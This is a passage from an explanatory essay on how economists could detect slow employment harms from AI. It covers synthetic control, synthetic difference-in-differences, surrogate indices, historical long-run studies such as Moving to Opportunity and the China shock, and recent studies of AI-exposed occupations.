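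Francis's other objection is harder to answer. Comparisons of real income between countries depend on which year's prices the statistician uses. Francis repeated the study with every reference year from 1960 to 2003, and p was below 0.10 in only 8 of the 44 versions. With 17 countries, p can be below 0.10 only if West Germany ranks first, since second place gives 2/17, or 0.12. In the other 36 versions, then, at least one country where nothing comparable had happened showed a larger ratio than West Germany.

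Francis also noted that the donor pool left out countries that did badly in the 1990s. According to the 2011 draft, Finland and Sweden had financial crises, Ireland had a boom, and all three got zero weight when the researchers put them back. Leaving them out therefore didn't change the mixture, but it may have affected the placebo test. Finland would probably have shown a large gap because of its crisis, and West Germany's gap might no longer have ranked first.

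Klößner and colleagues (2018), in *Comparative politics and the synthetic control method revisited*, found that the main estimate hardly changed with the software or the order of the variables in the dataset, but several of the checks on it did. They also found that the result depended especially on the United States. According to Abadie, leaving out any one of the five countries still gives a loss, so the direction of the effect seems more certain than its size. Fry (2023), in *A Method of Moments Approach to Asymptotically Unbiased Synthetic Controls*, chose the weights differently and also confirmed the original finding.

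### California's tobacco programme

In November 1988 California voters passed Proposition 99, which raised the cigarette tax by 25 cents a pack from January 1989 and paid for anti-smoking campaigns. The state's cigarette sales fell from an average of 116.0 packs per person per year in 1970–1988 to 60.4 in 1989–2000, according to the tutorial *Six Ways to Evaluate a Policy using R*. Much of that drop would have happened anyway, because smoking was declining nationwide.

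Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller (2010), in *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies*, built a synthetic California from Colorado, Connecticut, Montana, Nevada and Utah. They chose these from a donor pool of 38 states, which excluded the District of Columbia and 11 states that had started large tobacco programmes or raised cigarette taxes by 50 cents or more. In 1988, cigarette sales per person were 90.1 packs in California, 91.6 in synthetic California and 114.2 in the average donor state. By 2000, they were about 26 packs lower in California than in synthetic California.

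Mendez (2026), in *The Synthetic Control Method in Stata*, re-estimated the effect at an average of 19 packs a year between 1989 and 2000, about a third of the raw fall. The placebo p-value was 0.026 (1/39), the lowest possible with 38 donors. If the gap had grown by the same amount each year until it reached 26 packs, it would have averaged only 14, so an average of 19 means it opened quickly and grew more slowly later.

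An earlier regression study by Fichtenberg and Glantz, which Abadie and colleagues describe, found the same pattern with smaller numbers. It found that Proposition 99 sped up the decline in smoking by 2.72 packs a year until 1992 and by 0.67 packs a year from 1993 to 1997. These add up to a gap of about 3 packs in 1989, 5 in 1990, 8 in 1991, 11 in 1992 and 14 in 1997. The slowdown came after the state had diverted some of the tobacco money to other medical services and the governor had halted the advertising campaign, which later returned with a smaller budget.

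The two cases therefore need to be judged over different periods. California's programme had an effect almost at once, and the main risk was overestimating how much it would continue to achieve. With reunification, the main risk was missing the damage, because it came late.

### Abadie's conditions and the problem of time

Abadie's guide lists the conditions under which synthetic control works. The effect must be large compared with fluctuations specific to the treated unit, such as those caused by a strike in one state. A recession that hits every unit cancels out of the comparison. There must be similar units, called donors, that the change does not affect, even through spillovers. People must also not react to the change before it takes place.

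Several of the conditions concern time. The estimate needs many years of data from before the change, because a short match may be luck. Abadie and colleagues explain why with a model of the outcome in a place that the change has not affected. In simplified form, it is

Yⱼ(t) = d(t) + f(t) × sⱼ + eⱼ(t)

Here d(t) is a trend that every unit shares; f(t) is a force that varies over time, such as the interest rate; sⱼ is unit j's sensitivity to that force; and eⱼ(t) is a chance shock. If f(t) never changed, the units would move in parallel and difference-in-differences would be enough. Because it does change, the mixture must have the same sensitivity as the treated unit. Nobody can observe s directly, but a mixture with the wrong sensitivity is unlikely to follow the treated unit through decades of changing interest rates.

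With only a few years of data from before the change, the mixture may match chance shocks instead of the underlying movements. *Synthetic Controls in Action* (Abadie and Vives-i-Bastida, 2022) shows this in simulations with 20 periods of earlier data and 19 donors, only one of which shared the treated unit's underlying movements. The method gave that donor almost all the weight when the shocks were small, but less than half when they were eight times as large. Adding more donors makes this worse, because there are more ways to reproduce the shocks by accident. Fry cites a proof by Ferman and Pinto that, when the match is imperfect and the donors are few, the estimate stays biased however many years of earlier data there are.

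Long records can also mislead, because the model assumes that each unit's sensitivity stays the same, and over several decades it may not. An office worker in 1985 and one in 2020 share a job title but respond differently to a fall in the price of computers. Because of such structural breaks, Abadie suggests giving more weight to recent years.

After the change, the researcher needs enough years for the effect to appear. Abadie calls waiting for the effect to run its course "obvious but unsatisfying", and recommends using leading indicators or surrogates, which are early measurements that predict the later outcome. For job losses, vacancies might be a useful early measure, since an employer who plans to shrink a department usually stops advertising jobs before anyone leaves. An early measure helps only if past cases show that it predicts the later outcome. Effects can also fade after a strong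 start, so a harm that appears in the first year may not last.

### Why later years are harder to judge

Each year's gap mixes the real effect with the error in the counterfactual, and that error tends to grow. Cattaneo, Feng and Titiunik (2021), in *Prediction Intervals for Synthetic Control Methods*, separate two sources of error. The weights may be wrong, because researchers estimated them from limited data. New shocks also hit the treated unit and the donors after the change, and these are harder to allow for because they may not resemble earlier ones. Their method combines both sources into a prediction interval, a range that should contain the real effect with a stated probability.

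Wrong weights cause the largest errors when conditions move outside the range in the researcher's data. Suppose that for each percentage point interest rates rise, employment in the treated occupation falls half a point more than in its synthetic version. While rates stay within a one-point band, the error never exceeds half a point and looks like noise. If rates then rise by five points, as US rates did in 2022 and 2023, a gap of 2.5 points appears, which the researcher might mistake for an effect of AI.

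Shocks add up if they last. Suppose random shocks change the gap between the treated unit and its synthetic version each year, typically by 1 percent, and never fade. The typical gap is then 1 percent after one year, 2 percent after four and 3.2 percent after ten. A researcher who relied on one-year errors would draw a 95 percent band of about 2 percent either side. That band would contain the truth 95 percent of the time in the first year, 67 percent in the fourth and only 46 percent in the tenth. A band of 6.2 percent either side would be right for year ten, but the researcher would have to know that the shocks last to choose it. Twenty or thirty years of data are often too few to tell lasting shocks from temporary ones.

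Abadie and colleagues ended their German and Californian studies after roughly a decade, which they called a reasonable limit on plausible prediction. A large effect can still be detected within that limit. In the tutorial *Synthetic Control with Prediction Intervals*, West German GDP is below the 99 percent prediction interval in 7 of the 13 years after reunification.

Checking 13 separate years, like having 20 teams study the same question, also makes it more likely that a significant gap will turn up by chance. *Uncertainty Quantification in Synthetic Controls with Staggered Treatment Adoption* (Cattaneo, Feng and colleagues, 2023) develops uncertainty bands that hold for all years together and applies them to seven European countries that opened their economies in the early 1990s. In all seven, income over the next ten years was lower than the synthetic control predicted. Once uncertainty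 was included, no single country's gap could be distinguished from zero, but the average gap across the countries could. Pooling many affected units can therefore reveal a harm that can't be detected in any one of them.

### Synthetic difference-in-differences

Ordinary synthetic control needs a mixture that reaches the same level as the treated unit. Difference-in-differences needs only the same trend, but usually gives every comparison unit equal weight, whether or not it moved like the treated one. Dmitry Arkhangelsky and colleagues combined the two in synthetic difference-in-differences:

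effect = [Y₁(after) − Y₁(before)] − [w₂(Y₂(after) − Y₂(before)) + … + wₙ(Yₙ(after) − Yₙ(before))]

Y(after) is a unit's average over the years after the change. Y(before) is a weighted average of the earlier years, with more weight on those that best predict the donors' later outcomes. The donor weights only have to make the mixture run parallel to the treated unit, so a constant gap between the two does not matter. A penalty on large weights spreads the weight over more donors, so the estimate depends less on any one country or state.

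Suppose an employment index for an exposed occupation falls from 100 to 97 while the unweighted average of its donors rises from 90 to 95. Difference-in-differences gives an effect of −8. If the donors whose past trend resembled the occupation's rose only from 90 to 93, synthetic difference-in-differences gives −6. Ordinary synthetic control might find no usable mixture because the donors start too low.

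The tutorial *Synthetic Difference-in-Differences (SDID) in Stata* applies the method to data on a California programme, in which only 12 of 1,209 yearly observations come from a state with the programme in force. The method usually produces a single average over the years after the change, which is a drawback when judging a gradual harm. If a shortfall grows by 1 point a year, its five-year average is 3 points, although it has reached 5 points by the fifth year. Researchers can avoid this by estimating each year separately, but those estimates are noisier.

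### What could stand in for a world without AI

Proposition 99 began on a known date in one state, and 38 other states carried on more or less as before. AI reached almost every country within a few years and almost every office occupation at once. A national forecast such as Amodei's is the hardest to test with this method, because any country rich enough to resemble the United States also has access to the same AI systems, and a country without them would be a poor stand-in for the American economy.

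Smaller units offer more choice, but AI may affect the donors too, the same problem that difference-in-differences has with its comparison group. The method then measures

estimated effect = true effect on the treated unit − weighted average of the effects on the donors

If AI cuts employment by 5 points in the treated country and 3 points among its donors, the estimated effect is only 2 points. The German study may have the same problem. If reunification drew investment away from Austria, synthetic West Germany's income was too low and reunification cost more than estimated.

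Spillovers can also exaggerate the harm, as in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, and can even produce a gap when total employment has not changed. If AI moves 50,000 people from one occupation of a million workers to another of the same size, employment falls by 5 percent in the first and rises by 5 percent in the second, a gap of 10 points. Critics who say that spillovers hide the damage and those who say that they exaggerate it may both be right, about different outcomes. A judge needs to know whether the donors gained or lost before drawing a conclusion.

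The occupations with the least AI use also tend to differ from those with the most. Before 2022, software developers had higher pay and faster growth than almost any other occupation, and no mixture of roofers, cleaners and cooks would reproduce that history. Matching changes instead of levels helps a little, but a mixture that matches developers' growth in the 2010s may still respond differently from developers when interest rates rise.

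There is no clear start date either. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but employers began using AI at different times, and some may have slowed their hiring in anticipation. Synthetic control estimates each year's effect separately, so a researcher who sets the start too early should find gaps near zero in the first years. But the pandemic complicates the choice of date. With an early start, weights based on data up to 2019 must predict through the upheaval of 2020 and 2021. Weights based on data up to 2022 may match how occupations reacted to lockdowns, which is little help in predicting how they would have fared afterwards.

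The systems people call AI also keep changing. The Californian estimate measures the effect of the programme as it ran, through budget cuts and about 140 local smoking ordinances. Likewise, a gap in 2024 measures the effect of the systems that employers had by 2024. It may be a good estimate and still be of little use for predicting effects in 2028, when different systems will be in use.

Some donor pools are less affected by these problems than others. Researchers can compare firms that adopted AI early with similar firms that have not adopted it yet. For regions, they can look for places where a regulator, a language barrier or slow internet has delayed the technology. Donors can also be things other than places or people. One study of spoken language used words that ChatGPT does not favour.

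Donors of this kind run out during the long wait that a slow harm requires. Suppose 100 comparable firms have not adopted AI, and a fifth of those remaining adopt it each year. After five years 33 are left, and after ten years 11, which is too few to reach a p-value of 0.05 even if the adopters suffered enormously. The firms that still haven't adopted AI by then are probably unusual in other ways. Abadie and colleagues ended the Californian study in 2000 partly because other states were adopting similar measures.

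In Fry's method, units that adopt the change late cannot be donors, but their earlier history can help to choose the donors' weights. The method still needs some donors that never adopt, as does the one Cattaneo and colleagues developed for changes that reach different units at different times.

When every unit has adopted AI to some degree, the best remaining comparison is between more and less exposed units. Suppose the treated group has an AI exposure of 0.4, its donors have 0.1, and the gap in employment is 3 points. If harm rises in proportion to exposure, the full effect on the treated group is 3 × 0.4/(0.4 − 0.1), or 4 points. But if employers cut staff only once AI can do most of a job, harm isn't proportional to exposure, and this estimate could be far too high or far too low.

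### Publishing the weights before the outcome

The weights depend only on data from before the change, so researchers can publish them before anyone knows the result. Abadie compares this to the plans that experimenters register before a trial, which stop them from trying many analyses and reporting the one they like. Once the weights are public, anyone can calculate the counterfactual each year by adding 0.42 of Austria's figure, 0.22 of America's and so on, then compare the total with West Germany's actual figure.

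Someone who predicts that AI will cut employment in an occupation could do the same now with someone who doubts it. They would agree on the donors, the weights, and the date and gap that would settle the matter. They should also fix the exact data series and publish the code, because in the German dispute Francis's results depended on the reference year for prices, and Klößner and colleagues' results depended on the software. They need at least 19 donors to be able to reach a p-value of 0.05.

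For AI, the two sides also have to decide what to do when a donor becomes affected. They might agree to drop any donor whose use of AI passes a set level, and to recompute the weights from the old data without it. If most of the donors had to be dropped, each side would be tempted to keep the ones that suited it, so they should also agree in advance on the minimum number of donors needed for a verdict.

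## Long-run studies: how often early results mislead

Researchers are tempted to judge early when their comparison group shrinks every year, as a pool of firms without AI would. The risk depends on how often later results change the verdict. Economists remember several famous cases where the verdict changed. Technology companies, which run thousands of experiments a year, say this seldom happens, at least when the question is whether an effect is good or bad.

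### Moving to Opportunity

Between 1994 and 1998 the US housing department ran a lottery to help poor families move to better neighbourhoods. The experiment, Moving to Opportunity, enrolled 4,604 families with children from public or subsidised housing in Baltimore, Boston, Chicago, Los Angeles and New York. Some won a rent voucher that for the first year they could use only in areas where under 10 percent of people were poor. Others won an ordinary voucher, and a control group won neither.

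For about fifteen years, studies found no economic benefit from moving. *Experimental Analysis of Neighborhood Effects* (Kling, Liebman and Katz, 2005) found no significant overall effect on adults' economic self-sufficiency four to seven years after the lottery. *Long-Term Neighborhood Effects on Low-Income Families* (Ludwig, Duncan and colleagues, 2013), which drew on interviews with the families after 10 to 15 years, again found none, although some measures of adults' health had improved. Children's reading and maths scores were also unchanged, even among those who were below school age at the time of the lottery.

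Chetty, Hendren and Katz (2016), in *The Effects of Exposure to Better Neighborhoods on Children*, then linked the families to tax records up to 2012. Children under 13 at the lottery whose families won the restricted voucher earned $1,624 a year more in their mid-twenties than the control group. Only 48 percent of those families had used the voucher, and the estimated gain for the children who moved with it was $3,477 a year, or 31 percent. The ordinary voucher reduced neighbourhood poverty about half as much as the restricted one, and its estimated effect on earnings was also half as large.

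Children who were 13 to 18 at the lottery showed no gain. Their estimated loss of $967 a year was too small to distinguish from chance, but Chetty and colleagues suggest that changing neighbourhood in adolescence may be disruptive. The adults still showed no gain either.

The earlier researchers had therefore been right about adults, and their data were good enough to support that conclusion. Ludwig and colleagues estimated that the restricted voucher changed an index of self-sufficiency by −0.029 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.040, which rules out a gain of more than about 0.05. For young children, the outcome did not exist yet, because a child who was eight in 1996 was only 20 in 2008. When Chetty and colleagues used only data up to 2008 and did not split the children by age, they found no effect, like the earlier researchers.

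The gain for young children is unlikely to be a fluke of testing many groups. Chetty and colleagues had a reason to split the children by age before they looked at the results, because their earlier study of five million families who moved had found larger gains for younger children. When they accounted for all the subgroups earlier researchers had examined, the probability of such results arising by chance was below 1 percent. Their estimate of the gain over a whole career, about $302,000, is less certain because they extrapolated it from incomes in the mid-twenties.

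In the same experiment, children's test scores, the obvious early measure of their prospects, stayed flat while their later earnings rose. Researchers who followed up after four to seven years found far fewer arrests for violent crime among the young people, but Ludwig and colleagues found no sign of this benefit at 10 to 15 years.

The time needed to judge some harms from AI could depend on people's ages in the same way. If graduates who fail to find a first office job in 2026 never catch up, the full loss will show in the earnings of 35-year-olds in the late 2030s, and a larger sample would not reveal it sooner.

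### The China shock

In the 1990s many economists concluded that trade with poor countries did little harm to American workers. Their data predated most of the growth in Chinese exports, which sped up after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Their estimates were reasonable for the period they covered but did not reliably predict the effects of trade in the next one.

David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson changed the earlier conclusion with *The China Syndrome* (2013). They compared 722 local labour markets in the US between 1990 and 2007, and measured each one's exposure by how much its industries competed with Chinese imports. To separate the effect of China's growing capacity from that of changes in American demand, they used Chinese exports to eight other rich countries. More exposed areas ended up with higher unemployment, fewer people in the labour force and lower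 wages. Import competition explained about a quarter of the national fall in manufacturing employment.

*On the Persistence of the China Shock* (2021), by the same three economists, followed the areas until 2019, though Chinese import competition had stopped growing around 2010. Over the whole period, import competition had cut the share of people working in manufacturing by 1.54 percentage points and the share with any job by about 1.3 points, or 86 percent as much. Economists had expected displaced workers to find other jobs or move away, but the fall in overall employment remained nine years after the shock had levelled off.

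*Places versus People*, a 2025 study by the same economists and two others, used records of individual workers and again complicated the earlier findings. The number of jobs in the exposed areas had more than recovered after 2010, but the share of people in work had not. The new jobs were mostly in services such as health care, education and retail, and went largely to immigrants and to people who had been too young to work when the shock hit. The former factory workers mostly stayed in those areas and did not fully recover their earnings.

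Someone assessing the same areas in 2019 could therefore have called them recovered or still damaged, depending on whether the measure was the number of jobs, the share of people in work, or the incomes of the workers who were there at the start.

### Telephone operators

An older case of automation shows the same split. In the early twentieth century, operating a telephone switchboard was one of the most common jobs for young American women. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T installed mechanical switching in more than half of the US network, city by city, and most operator jobs disappeared.

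James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross's *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024) compares cities that switched to mechanical telephone exchanges at different times. Young women who came of working age after their city had switched were as likely to have a job as earlier cohorts had been, because clerical work and services such as restaurants had grown. But linked census records show that women who were operators at the time of the switch were more likely than similar women to be in lower-paid occupations or out of work ten years later.

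A check one year after a city automated its telephone service would have found harm, but a survey of its young women a decade later would have found none. Neither would have shown how the former operators were doing, because that requires following the same people over time. Amodei's forecast concerns entry-level jobs, so the people he warned about correspond to the later cohorts of young women, who came through well. That counts somewhat against his forecast, but AT&T automated one occupation while clerical work was expanding. AI is reaching clerical work and most other office occupations at the same time.

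### Electricity, computers and the J-curve

People have also judged too early how new technology affects productivity, the output that an economy gets from its workers and capital. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The economic historian Paul David replied in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that electricity had also had little visible effect on productivity at a similar stage. Power stations opened in the early 1880s, but around 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories, and factory productivity didn't surge until the 1920s.

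Factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor that turned the same shafts and belts. The big gains came later, after they gave each machine its own motor and rebuilt the factory around the order of the work. Computers followed a similar pattern over a shorter period. Output per hour in the US grew by about 1.5 percent a year from 1973 to 1995 and by nearly 3 percent a year in the decade after that.

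Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson modeled this pattern in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). A new general-purpose technology requires investments that national accounts mostly omit, such as redesigning processes and retraining staff. Suppose a firm's 100 workers make 100 units a year, and the firm moves ten of them to redesigning the work around AI. Output falls to 90 units and measured productivity falls by 10 percent, although the ten workers are producing something valuable. When they finish, the firm makes 120 units. Measured productivity rises by a third, from 90 to 120, though the new method is only a fifth better than the old one. The initial dip and steep climb give the curve its J shape.

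The three economists applied the method to computer hardware and software and estimated that US productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent above the official measure. Uncounted investment on that scale could also hide the early effects of AI. It would also delay some of the harm, since firms that have not yet reorganised their work have less reason to cut staff.

The J-curve can easily be used to keep postponing judgement, but it also implies that firms are spending heavily on reorganisation now, which can be checked before the payoff arrives. If surveys found that firms had bought AI subscriptions and changed nothing else, the J-curve could not explain the dip.

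### Experiments in which early results held

These cases are all famous because the verdict changed, so they are a poor guide to how often verdicts change. Suppose only one early result in twenty later reverses, but people are twenty times as likely to remember a result that reversed as one that held up. About half of the results people remembered would then be reversals.

Online platforms offer a better sample because they test thousands of changes on randomly chosen users and keep some tests running. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports what 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities agreed on at a day-long workshop. Most thought that effects rarely change sign between the short run and the long run, and that published work exaggerates how often they do because reversals are more interesting. Microsoft researchers, for example, could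 not find one experiment in which a significant result later became significant in the other direction.

The best numbers come from Netflix. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) compared conclusions from the first 14 days of tests of the company's recommendation algorithms, after a statistical correction, with conclusions from 63 days. The two agreed about 95 percent of the time.

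That figure makes the early results look more reliable than they were. About 79 percent of the 63-day results were not significant, so a rule that declared every test insignificant on day one would have matched the 63-day result 79 percent of the time. The 63-day outcome was also an average over all 63 days, including the first 14. The two-week method found only 65 percent of the improvements that were significant at 63 days, and about a fifth of the improvements it reported were not significant at 63 days. However, it never recommended a change that turned out to be significantly harmful.

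This trade-off makes sense for Netflix. Zhang and colleagues calculate that the company would need about 53 percent more two-week tests to find as many improvements as it does with two-month tests, and shorter tests could free up enough capacity for far more than that. Missing one improvement matters little when another test starts the next week. But a government deciding whether AI is damaging employment has only one economy and cannot make up for a missed effect by running more trials.

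The historical cases fit these numbers better than they seem to. Early research on Moving to Opportunity, the China shock and the productivity of electricity found no effect, and later research found one. None of the findings changed from a significant benefit to a significant harm or the reverse, the kind of reversal that the platform experts call rare. These cases are closer to the 35 percent of real improvements that the Netflix method missed. A clear early effect is therefore fairly good evidence of the effect's direction, but an early finding of no effect is much weaker evidence that there is none.

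The size of an effect is less stable than its direction. A badging feature at Pinterest at first raised daily users by 7 percent, but the gain later shrank to 2.5 percent. At the music service Pandora, the effect of showing more or fewer adverts could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months.

### When the sign does change

For one group of users, Facebook switched off some of the signals that push low-quality material, such as clickbait, down the feed. After one month these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4 percent more posts and other items. After two years they were less active than everyone else. When Microsoft's Bing deliberately made its search results worse, users searched more at first, because they had to rephrase their queries, and then came back less often.

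Sigerson and colleagues list changes to content quality, aggressive charging in games and some pricing tests among the few settings where reversals are more common. In the quality cases, the damage itself raises the early measure, because people click on bait or repeat a failed search and take months to lose patience. This matters for judging AI's effect on shared knowledge, since heavy use of a chatbot or a feed full of generated articles could be a sign of either satisfaction or decline.

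Platforms' records are also a selected sample. Teams tend to stop ordinary experiments early when the effects are very large, and they stop obviously bad ones fastest, so there is less long-run data on harmful changes than on helpful ones. Teams also reserve long tests for their most important features. The experts at the workshop believed that reversals are rare but acknowledged that there is little systematic public evidence for this.

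Product tests differ from economy-wide change in ways that more platform data cannot fix. A test alters one feature for some users while everything else stays the same. Employers adopting AI also change wages, prices and the behaviour of their competitors, and the technology improves as they use it. Sigerson and colleagues explicitly leave out the combined effect of many changes, which is how a gradual harm from AI would probably build up. The platform results make it reasonable to trust the direction of a clear early effect, but they are little help in predicting how AI's effects will grow over ten years.

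### The surrogate index

Researchers who cannot wait for the long-run result do better to forecast it from leading indicators, as Abadie advises, than to assume that the early effect will last. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this approach for experiments whose main outcome is years away, combining several surrogates, or short-term outcomes, into one forecast.

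The method needs two sets of data. In the experiment, researchers know who received the treatment and what happened to them in the short run. In a separate historical dataset, they know people's short-run and long-run outcomes but not who was treated. They start with the historical data and run a regression:

long-run outcome = b₀ + b₁ × surrogate₁ + b₂ × surrogate₂ + … + background characteristics + error

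They then use the coefficients to predict a long-run outcome for each person in the experiment. The estimated long-run effect is the average prediction for the treated group minus the average for the control group. In the simplest case, this equals b₁ times the effect on the first surrogate, plus b₂ times the effect on the second, and so on.

Suppose past data showed that each 10 percent fall in an occupation's vacancies tended to be followed five years later by a 2 percent fall in its employment, and that each 10 percent fall in junior hiring tended to be followed by a 3 percent fall. If AI had cut vacancies by 15 percent and junior hiring by 10 percent, the index would forecast a 6 percent fall in employment, with 3 points from each measure.

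Besides a fair comparison between treated and untreated people, the forecast depends on two assumptions:

- Surrogacy: among people with the same surrogates and background, knowing who was treated tells you nothing more about the long-run outcome. The whole effect has to pass through the early measures.
- Comparability: the early measures predict the long-run outcome in the same way in the historical data as in the experiment.

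### The job-training test

Athey and colleagues tried the method on Greater Avenues to Independence (GAIN), a Californian programme from the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. In Riverside County, researchers had randomly assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group. Over nine years, the programme raised the share of people employed in an average quarter by 6.4 percentage points.

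Athey and colleagues then acted as if they knew only the first few quarters in Riverside. They built the index from data on 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, ignoring which of them had been in the programme and using employment, earnings and welfare receipt as surrogates. The table compares the index's forecasts with the simpler assumption that the average effect so far will last.

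| Quarters of data | Average effect so far (points) | Surrogate index (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 8.7 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 11.0 | 4.7 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

After a year and a half, the programme's average effect was nearly double the true nine-year figure, because the programme got people into work quickly and the control group later caught up. The index's estimate at the same point was almost exactly right. With only one or two quarters of data, its estimate was far too low, so the index also requires a minimum wait.

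Athey and colleagues had the actual nine-year results, so they could check the assumptions. With six quarters of surrogates, surrogacy held up well, as knowing who had been in the programme changed the prediction by only 0.4 points, which was indistinguishable from zero. Comparability failed, because employment in Riverside was about 1.1 points lower than the other counties' data predicted, a statistically significant difference. The forecast was still good, but nobody could have known that in advance.

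Without the assumptions, the data leave the true effect very uncertain. If surrogacy might fail, the effect could lie anywhere between −18.6 and +12.4 points, and if comparability might fail, between −7.6 and +19.4. Most of the index's apparent precision therefore comes from assuming that the past relationship holds. No test can refute surrogacy until the long-run outcome is observed, because neither dataset contains both the treatment and the outcome.

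Elsewhere the method has done well on average, with some bias. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), its estimates from one month of data matched those from 18 months of actual revenue. *Estimating long term treatment effects* compared the index with the real results of nine long-running trials in poor countries. The index understated positive long-run effects by 0.05 standard deviations on average, probably in part because the trials did not measure every route by which the treatment worked. If AI harms workers through routes that nobody measures, an index would probably understate the harm too.

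### How the assumptions could fail for AI

The Riverside study used a lottery, but exposure to AI isn't assigned by lottery. To use a surrogate index, economists would first need to know how much AI had changed the surrogates, and measuring that raises all the same difficulties with exposure scores and comparison groups.

Surrogacy fails if the treatment goes on acting after the early measurements. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (Hartog, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports violations of both assumptions in 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash and names continued exposure as a common cause. Vacancies in 2026 cannot reflect what the AI systems of 2029 will do. Surrogacy also fails if AI harms people by a route that bypasses the early measures, for example by weakening their bargaining power over pay while hiring stays the same. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (Hung and Chen, 2026) offers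 a correction for some hidden influences on the data but shows that no correction of this kind can recover such a direct effect.

A hidden factor that affects both the early measure and the later outcome can even reverse the forecast. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a streaming service whose subscribers differ in how much free time they have. People with more free time watch more and are also less likely to cancel. If a change makes them watch a lot more and makes people with less free time watch slightly less, total viewing rises, which would predict fewer cancellations, but cancellations increase. Junior hiring, which some economists treat as an early sign of AI's effect, has a similar weakness. Firms with growing sales hire more juniors and also keep more staff later, so junior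 hiring predicts later employment partly because both depend on sales. If AI cut junior hiring at firms whose sales were still growing, a forecast based on junior hiring would overstate later job losses at those firms.

Comparability may be the hardest assumption to defend. To learn how vacancies predict employment ten years later, economists need data that start in 2016 or earlier, before employers had generative AI. In those data, many of the sharp falls in vacancies came from recessions, after which employers hired again. If AI removes the work, a similar fall could mean a permanent loss of jobs, and the index would overestimate future employment. It would underestimate employment if employers were only pausing recruitment until they knew what AI could do. Platforms have the same problem on a smaller scale. The experts at the 2026 workshop warned that an index learned from experiments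 on notifications could be very misleading for experiments on ranking.

### Writing code and releasing software

In software, an early measure can quickly stop predicting the outcome. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. As a check, they applied the same method to coding tools that do not use AI.

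The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, interactive agents that work alongside the developer, and autonomous agents that work alone. Autocomplete raised the number of commits (saved bundles of changes) by about 40 percent. Adding interactive agents brought the increase to 140 percent, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180 percent. The number of projects that developers worked on rose by only 50 percent, and the number of releases (finished versions that other people can use) by 30 percent. New apps became more common in four large app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise.

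Before AI, commits would have been a reasonable surrogate for releases. Given the 180 percent rise in commits, an index built on data from those years would have forecast far more new software than developers released. Both assumptions failed at once because AI changed how many commits go into a release.

Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by bottlenecks. People still have to review the code, combine it and decide what to release. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort is 0.25, which means that more of one can barely make up for a lack of the other. With equal weights on the two, a simplified version of their model is

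output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

If code rises by 180 percent and human effort stays the same, output rises by 24 percent. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise output by only 26 percent.

The J-curve suggests that releases may instead lag because firms have not yet reorganised work around the new tools. If so, releases should start to catch up with commits over the next few years even if the tools don't improve, whereas if human review is the obstacle, the gap should last until AI can do the reviewing too. Demirer and colleagues also cannot tell whether people are ignoring the new apps because the apps are poor or because people haven't discovered them yet.

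Programmers are hard to lay off while they are the bottleneck in releasing software, so a 180 percent rise in commits is not a sign that their jobs are about to disappear. But if AI removes that bottleneck, the change could come quickly, after years in which releases and employment both looked stable. The amount of code that reaches users without human review would be a better early warning than the amount of code AI writes.

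## What employment studies since ChatGPT can and cannot rule out

Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, economists have compared employment in occupations with high and low AI exposure, mostly in the United States. Most have found no clear decline in highly exposed occupations as a whole, but employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in those occupations has fallen well behind that of their peers. The studies are too imprecise to rule out that AI has displaced some workers, and they cannot yet show that AI caused the gap for young workers.

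### Studies that found no overall decline

Researchers at the Budget Lab, a policy research centre at Yale, track the occupational mix, the share of workers in each occupation. If employers were replacing people with AI on a large scale, the mix should be shifting unusually fast away from occupations exposed to AI. In Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, the team described a broadly stable labour market over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* reports that the mix has changed about as quickly as it did after computers (from 1984) and the internet (from 1996) came into commercial use.

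The tracker would have picked up a sudden collapse in office work. It is much less sensitive to changes inside an occupation. If accounting firms stop hiring graduates but keep their senior staff, the share of workers who are accountants falls only slowly.

In May 2026 Martha Gimbel, Joshua Kendall and Ryan Nunn of the Budget Lab followed up using synthetic difference-in-differences and again found no clear decline in exposed occupations. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026) puts their margin of error at about plus or minus 0.008 percentage points of total employment. For an occupation that employs 0.2 percent of all workers, that is 4 percent of its jobs.

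Payroll records also show no general decline in employment. The August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, follows 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at firms that use the payroll company ADP. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment at these firms grew about 6 percent overall and about 4 percent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

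Chen, Kane and colleagues (2025), in *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings*, looked at pay as well. They used the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official US unemployment rate, from January 2010 to August 2025. They scored each occupation by the share of its tasks for which people had used Claude, and compared occupations above the median with the rest. Using synthetic difference-in-differences, they found that weekly earnings rose by $89 (in 2010 prices) in the exposed occupations and unemployment barely changed.

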